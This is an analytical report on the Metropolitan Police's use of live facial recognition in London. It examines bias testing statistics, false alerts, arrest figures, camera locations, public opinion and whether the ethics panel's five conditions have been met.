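*Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), on the police website Science & Technology in Policing, summarised the findings fairly carefully, saying that there were settings at which differences between groups were not statistically significant. Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* went further, describing performance as "the same across race and gender". So did a letter to a parliamentary committee, published by the UK Parliament, which cited the test as showing that facial recognition could "effectively eliminate bias in identification in the near future".

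A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. When there are few errors to count, even a large, real difference may not be statistically significant. Pete Fussey, who had observed the Met's trials, raised this objection in August 2025. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes his complaint that the Met's conclusions rested on "just seven false matches". There were actually 12 false matches, involving seven people. The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* adds that the test covered only 34.5 hours, all in sunny weather.

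None of the seven people falsely matched at 0.6 was White. Mansfield reported no significant imbalance, but gave no figure for how likely this pattern was to occur by chance. White participants made 45% of the walks, so by a rough calculation, if false matches were equally likely for everyone, the chance that all seven would come from the other two groups is about 1.5%. The age pattern is more striking, since all seven were between 21 and 30, a group that made only about a quarter of the walks. Choosing a comparison after seeing the results makes it look more significant than it is, so the seven cases don't prove bias at 0.6, but they don't show that the software treats everyone alike either.

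Mansfield also estimated false positive rates for a list of 10,000 that reflected the people the Met arrests. At a threshold of 0.6, the rates were about one in 4,300 for Black men, one in 4,700 for Black women and one in 4,600 for Asian men, but below one in 10,000 for Asian women and for White people of either sex. These estimates come from still photographs and depend on very few people, one of whom the software confused with five others.

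The true positive results have a similar weakness. At 0.6 the software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks, against 90% for everyone else in the comparison. Chance would produce a gap that large 5.1% of the time, just over the 5% cut-off the NPL had set. The data are equally consistent with almost no gap and with one of about 14 percentage points. A lower recognition rate would not lead to more wrongful stops of Black women, but it would make the system worse at finding those who were missing or in danger.

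The NPL published these group comparisons only for a threshold of 0.6, and Mansfield warned that they could change at others. The size of the gap for Black women at 0.64, the Met's current threshold, is therefore unclear.

Under-20s had a true positive rate of 83%, and the difference from older people was significant. But most of the young participants came on the busiest day, when taller people often hid shorter ones from the camera. Mansfield attributed the lower rate to a combination of age, height and crowding.

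The NPL's definition of "equitable" also allowed some differences between groups. A system qualified if it performed identically for all groups, if the differences were not statistically significant, or if they were too small to matter in practice. The last test is sensible for a single day's deployment but harder to apply to a force that scans more than three million faces a year, because differences that are negligible on one day can add up.

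According to the Jersey Evening Post, Big Brother Watch read the report as confirming racial and sex biases that the police could reduce by adjusting the settings. That reading is closer to the NPL's findings than "no bias", although the evidence of sex bias is weak.

Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, called the test "a snapshot of a single version of a single system" at a parliamentary hearing in May 2023. New versions need new tests, but these may not require data from new crowds. In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the 2022 data to test a system from another company, Corsight. The Metropolitan Police website still cites the 2023 study as its evidence on bias.

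### Eight of the ten people were Black

The Met's 2025 annual report gave evidence from actual deployments. Eight of the 10 people the system wrongly flagged between September 2024 and September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, while Big Brother Watch (2025) stressed the 80% figure.

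Even a sample of ten can reveal a large imbalance. If half the people passing the cameras had been Black, and everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of at least eight of the ten being Black would be about 5%. If 40% had been Black, it would be about 1%. Nobody seems to have counted the ethnicity of the passers-by, but only about one in seven Londoners is Black, according to the 2021 census. The imbalance is therefore very likely to be statistically significant, unless the crowds were very unlike London as a whole or the Met was testing something else.

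The algorithm is not the only possible cause. The software tends to confuse people who look alike, so if Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble somebody on it. The choice of locations also matters because it determines who walks past.

The consequences of these errors were limited. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) put the false alert rate at 0.0003% of faces scanned. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested nobody because of a false alert. The Met said in the same statement that independent testing "continued to show" consistent performance across demographic groups.

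### Bias in policing operations

The NPL tested software, but the panel asked about bias in policing operations, so even a system that never made a mistake could fail condition 2. If the police put cameras mainly in areas where many Black people live, or used watchlists that reflected biased decisions about whom to arrest, correct alerts would fall disproportionately on Black people. When the Minderoo Centre welcomed the study, it similarly asked whether accurate facial recognition could still make over-policing worse.

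The NPL also did not test what officers do after an alert. Mansfield put their review of matches outside the scope of the study, although that review is the main safeguard against a false match. The safeguard can fail, as it did when officers stopped Shaun Thompson.

Testing for operational bias would require records of whom the police put on watchlists, whom they stop and what happens next, broken down by ethnicity and sex. The Cambridge audit found that the Met had not recorded such a breakdown for stops, searches and arrests resulting from LFR. According to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett was still asking for assessments of bias in February 2026 and argued that LFR disproportionately affected Black and brown communities.

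Mansfield proposed that the police could check one part of this before a deployment by running the participants' photographs against the actual watchlist to estimate how false alerts would fall on different groups. This would account for who is on the list, which a software test using a perfectly balanced list cannot do.

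## Who has judged the conditions met, and who has not?

Many people have judged the Met's use of LFR since 2020, but very few have assessed it against the panel's five conditions. Most applied data protection law, human rights law or a checklist of their own. The panel has apparently revisited its conditions at least once, in a review that does not seem to be public.

### Berry and the panel

Siân Berry seems to have been the first to judge publicly whether the Met had met the conditions, when she complained on 11 February 2020 that it had not. She did not go through them one by one. In a statement published by the London Assembly, she argued from the trial results and the Essex study that LFR was ineffective and that the Met had used it in ways that abused Londoners' rights. By then the Met had written new rules, so evidence from the trials was a weak basis for judging conditions 3 to 5.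 Her complaint was stronger on condition 2, because nobody had yet published a test of whether the Met's software treated racial groups alike.

The Mayor disclosed the panel's later review in a written answer in December 2025, which Garbett quotes. He said the panel had recently "assessed the MPS against five ethical conditions" and made recommendations, which now guided his oversight. These are almost certainly the 2019 conditions. He did not say which of them the panel thought the Met had met, and the review does not seem to be publicly available, although the panel published its 2018 and 2019 reports. The recommendations suggest the panel wanted something to change, but it might have made some even if it was broadly content.

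### Commissioners and auditors

In January 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office said the Met had taken its advice into account and given assurances about limiting intrusion. The Office also asked the government for a binding code of practice. It was applying data protection law, which overlaps with condition 3 but does not require a judgement on whether the benefits outweigh public distrust.

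The Biometrics Commissioner, Paul Wiles, who oversaw police use of DNA and fingerprints, had been more critical. The notes to Berry's statement quote his annual report, published in March 2019, in which he called police deployment of the technology "chaotic" and said it had run ahead of legislation. Tony Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said in June 2019 that the lack of a law was unacceptable. Both men objected mainly to the absence of legislation, which the Met had no power to pass. On the day of the Stratford deployment, the Green group at City Hall posted that the Met had gone against the advice of all three commissioners, which was an overstatement in the Information Commissioner's case.

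In 2022, Cambridge's Minderoo Centre audited three police uses of facial recognition, one by the Met and two by South Wales Police, against its own legal and ethical criteria and found that all three fell short. Some of its questions, particularly those on bias, were close to the panel's. But the audit came out before the NPL's results and the 2024 policy, so it is now a better guide to the Met's first years of operational use than to its present practice.

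### City Hall is satisfied

Kaya Comer-Schwartz, the Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime, gave City Hall's current view in a letter to Garbett on 9 April 2026. She was satisfied that the Met had "adequate policy documentation, robust internal governance, and appropriate controls and measures". That is a favourable verdict on much of conditions 3 and 5, though she did not mention the conditions. Her only comment relevant to condition 1 was that fighting crime while keeping public confidence is "a delicate balance".

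Her letter states that, at the Met's threshold, the technology "does lead to statistically significant bias in relation to gender and race". She was citing the NPL study as reassurance, so this must be a misprint for "does not". Even the corrected sentence would overstate the study's findings, because the NPL did not publish comparisons between groups at the Met's current threshold.

Comer-Schwartz had taken the opposite position less than two years earlier, in July 2024, when she led Islington Council and voted for a motion calling for an immediate stop to LFR in the borough.

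Condition 5 required strict guidelines from MOPAC as well as from the Met. Comer-Schwartz's letter mentions none from MOPAC. It says that MOPAC's officials observe the Met's Facial Recognition Technology Board, offering support and criticism, and that the panel's work informs their priorities. The Mayor's answer in December added senior meetings with the Commissioner, but stressed that deploying LFR is the Met's decision alone. MOPAC has probably not written guidelines of its own, since these were the obvious places to mention them.

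In January 2026 Comer-Schwartz told the Assembly that MOPAC's review of LFR had led the Met to increase "the amount of pixels", which reduced disproportionality. She may have meant image resolution, or perhaps the match threshold.

MOPAC came closest to setting out rules in its response to the Home Office's consultation on a new law. It asked for a "serious harm" threshold for intrusive tools, national standards for testing accuracy and bias, and authorisation procedures with independent oversight. The Met's policy allows LFR deployments aimed at theft, and nobody outside the force has to approve them. So within a few months, City Hall told Garbett it was satisfied with the Met's controls and told the government the law should require stricter ones.

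### Garbett's figures on camera locations

Garbett wants the Met to stop using LFR immediately. Her February 2026 report does not assess the panel's conditions one by one, but it contains the most detailed public evidence on where the Met deploys the cameras, which is relevant to condition 2.

She counted 443 deployments between February 2020 and the end of 2025, 231 of them in 2025. Of the 443, 263 (59%) were in wards where White residents made up a smaller share of the population than the London average. In 2025, 145 of the 231 deployments (63%) were in such wards.

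These figures are consistent with biased choices of location, but do not establish it. Garbett does not give the share of all London wards that fall below the average. If it were 59%, an even spread of deployments would produce the same result. Residents are also an imperfect guide to who walks past a camera. Westminster had 75 deployments, the most of any borough, compared with 55 in Croydon, 35 in Newham and one in Barnet, but many of the people in the West End on any given day live elsewhere.

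The Met can answer that its deployments follow crime, since its policy ties most of them to hotspots. That would explain the pattern but would not settle whether condition 2 is met, because crime figures depend partly on where the police look for crime. Garbett asked whether arrests made with LFR push up an area's crime rate and so justify further deployments there. Officers told her they do not, because the rate is based on crimes, not arrests. She was still waiting for the Mayor to confirm this in writing.

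Her report also covers children on watchlists. According to figures the Met gave journalists at Liberty Investigates, the lists contained an average of 105 people under 18 each.

### The Assembly's vote

In July 2026 the London Assembly voted 14 to 3 to support the Met's continued use of LFR. The motion welcomed the High Court's ruling and cited more than 2,100 arrests and the small number of false alerts. It did not mention the panel's conditions. In February 2018, by contrast, the Assembly's oversight committee had asked the Mayor to consider suspending LFR until there was a clear legal framework and MOPAC had held a meaningful consultation.

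The vote carries some weight on condition 1, because the panel didn't specify who should judge it and elected representatives are an obvious choice. Cressida Dick made a similar point about balancing security and privacy in a 2018 lecture, saying it was "never for the police to decide where the slider should sit".

But other elected bodies have reached the opposite conclusion. Newham Council passed a motion against LFR in January 2023, and by February 2026 the Met had since used it there 31 times. Islington passed a motion against LFR in July 2024. The Assembly's own motion asked the Mayor and the Commissioner to write to every borough to reassure it about the technology and ask whether it supported deployments in its area.

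### What the arrests were for

For the year to September 2025, the Met reported 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests, or one arrest for every 3,000 or so faces scanned. Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* gives a breakdown:

- 549 arrests were of people wanted by the courts.
- 347 were of people wanted by the Met.
- 85 were for breaches of conditions, including those on registered sex offenders and stalkers.

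These figures add up to 981, so a few people presumably belonged to more than one group. The Metropolitan Police said that over a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. By then LFR had led to more than 1,400 arrests in all, and over 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned.

Garbett found that the most common offences were theft and related crimes such as burglary and handling stolen goods, followed by breaches of court orders, bail and similar requirements. There were no terrorism arrests. The Met had never used the missing person hotspot provision in its policy, and officers told her in 2026 that there were no missing people on the watchlists. Finding terrorists and missing people, which police and politicians often mention as benefits of LFR, has therefore added little or nothing so far to the case for it under condition 1.

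Both sides have described the people on the watchlist loosely. Big Brother Watch argued that the Met was not using the cameras to find serious wanted criminals. Replying to Garbett in Enfield Dispatch's *Assembly member urges rethink on Met's use of facial recognition technology*, the Met said LFR had taken more than 1,700 "dangerous offenders" off the streets since the start of 2024. It had arrested about that many people using LFR in that time, so it seems to have counted all of them as dangerous, including those arrested for theft or missing a court date.

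People who are not wanted by the police can also be dangerous. In January 2025 an alert in Denmark Hill, in south London, led officers to a registered sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026) reports that he received two years in prison. Officers probably would not have known about the breach that day without the camera.

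By Garbett's count, LFR led to 1,130 arrests in 2025, while officers stopped another 925 people and took no further action. The system produced only 12 false alerts that year, so nearly all of the 925 must have been correctly matched to the watchlist. Many were probably complying with their court orders. These stops still impose a burden, which is hard to measure because, as the Mayor told Garbett, the police do not have to record stopping and speaking to someone.

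### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met used cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture at the two ends of Croydon's high street. The cameras ran only during deployments, when officers were nearby. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (Metropolitan Police, 2026) reports that 24 operations produced one false alert and 173 arrests, 37 of them for breaches of court conditions.

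The cameras were about as productive per face scanned as the Met's deployments in general. A trial by the railway police in London was much less productive. The trial cost £320,000, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Met deployments in 2025 | Over 3 million | 1,130 | About 2,700 |
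| Croydon pilot | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Railway police trial | Over 500,000 | None directly from LFR | – |

The railway police are a separate force and may have used different software and a different kind of watchlist, so their trial does not test the Met's system. But it is a reminder that the number of faces scanned does not measure benefit.

The Met also reported that crime in the Croydon area was 10.5% lower than in the same six months a year earlier, and that offences against women and girls were 21% lower. Lindsey Chiswick cited the fall as a sign of how powerful the tool is. It is doubtful that the cameras caused most of it, for several reasons. One arrest every 35 minutes implies that they operated for about 101 hours, a little over 2% of the six months. The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime often falls anyway in places chosen when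 it is high. The Met had also used LFR vans in Croydon before the pilot, so the earlier period probably included some LFR use. The announcement gave no figures for a similar area without the cameras.

Arresting 173 people may well have prevented some crimes, especially as 61% of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon. But it is hard to know how many crimes the arrests prevented, or whether the same officers could have prevented as many in another way.

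No published comparison seems to answer that question for London as a whole. The Met said in its 2025 annual report that LFR produces more arrests than the same resources could without it. But the Mayor told Garbett in 2024 that the Met does not record the cost of deployments or the officer hours they take, and later that there had never been a business case. The only cost figure she could find was a 2023 estimate of £500,000 for hardware and software. Without a record of those hours, nobody can compare LFR's arrests per officer with those from ordinary patrols or visits to wanted people's homes.

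The Met highlighted the arrest in Croydon of a 36-year-old woman who had been at large for more than 20 years after failing to appear at court over an assault in 2004. Ordinary policing had not found her, but Garbett pointed out that she was probably about 15 at the time of the offence, and doubted whether the public would be as keen on LFR if they knew of such cases.

### What Londoners think

Sir Mark Rowley said in June 2026 that around 80% of Londoners supported LFR. He did not quote the question, but the figure matches MOPAC's Public Attitude Survey from early 2025, in which four in five supported it. Support rose to 85% for uses such as finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk of harming themselves. A majority in every borough and demographic group supported LFR.

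More than half of the arrests in the Met's annual report were of people wanted by the courts, so the 85% figure fits actual practice better than one might expect from the number of theft cases. But "wanted by the courts" may make many of the people police arrest sound like more serious offenders than they are.

Computer Weekly contrasted Rowley's claim with a survey of 2,000 UK adults by Face Int, a company that supplies facial recognition. Among Londoners, 66% said the technology was a step towards a surveillance society, and at least half were worried about wrongful identification, racial bias and how organisations store their facial data. If the sample reflected the UK population, it included only about 260 Londoners, so the 66% could be out by around six points either way. The questions also seem to have covered facial recognition generally, not just its use by the police.

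The two polls are compatible, because someone can support LFR as a way to catch violent criminals and still think that it brings a surveillance society closer. Neither poll measured how Londoners weigh the benefits against their distrust, which is the comparison condition 1 requires. An average also doesn't show whether distrust is higher among the people most affected. In the panel's 2019 survey, younger people and those from Asian, Black and mixed ethnic groups were much more likely to say they would stay away from events where the police were using LFR.

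### Expansion in 2026

In June 2026 the Met announced that it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by December and speed up their introduction across London from 2027. A business group, the New West End Company, was looking into ways to fund the scheme. The Met had promised an evaluation of the Croydon pilot, but Statewatch's *England* (2026) reported that the force had not released it in full and said its next annual report, due around October, would include information about the pilot. The Met may have finished an internal evaluation before deciding to expand, but it announced the expansion months before the public was due to see more than the headline results. Croydon councillors told Garbett that a promised consultation on the cameras had not taken place, although the Met says it holds engagement sessions with residents and councillors.

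Rowley told the Assembly in November 2025 that he would be "nervous about the chilling effects" of using LFR at a protest, though he did not rule it out. Six months later, in May 2026, the Met used it for the first time as part of a protest operation, at a march organised by the far-right activist known as Tommy Robinson.

The Met has also been trialling handheld devices that let an officer identify a person on the spot by scanning their face. Londoners learned of the trial in February 2026, when the Mayor confirmed it under questioning from Garbett, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). Computer Weekly noted that the Home Office had not yet responded to its consultation at that point, and the High Court had not yet ruled on LFR. The Met had already budgeted £763,000 for the technology in 2025/26, while stating on its website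 that it did not use it.

By June the Metropolitan Police website listed data protection and equality assessments for the handheld devices, but it is unclear whether the Met finished them before the trial began. The panel wrote its five conditions for LFR, so they do not strictly apply to the devices, but its 14 questions about new technology do. It is also unclear whether the Met worked through those questions before the trial.
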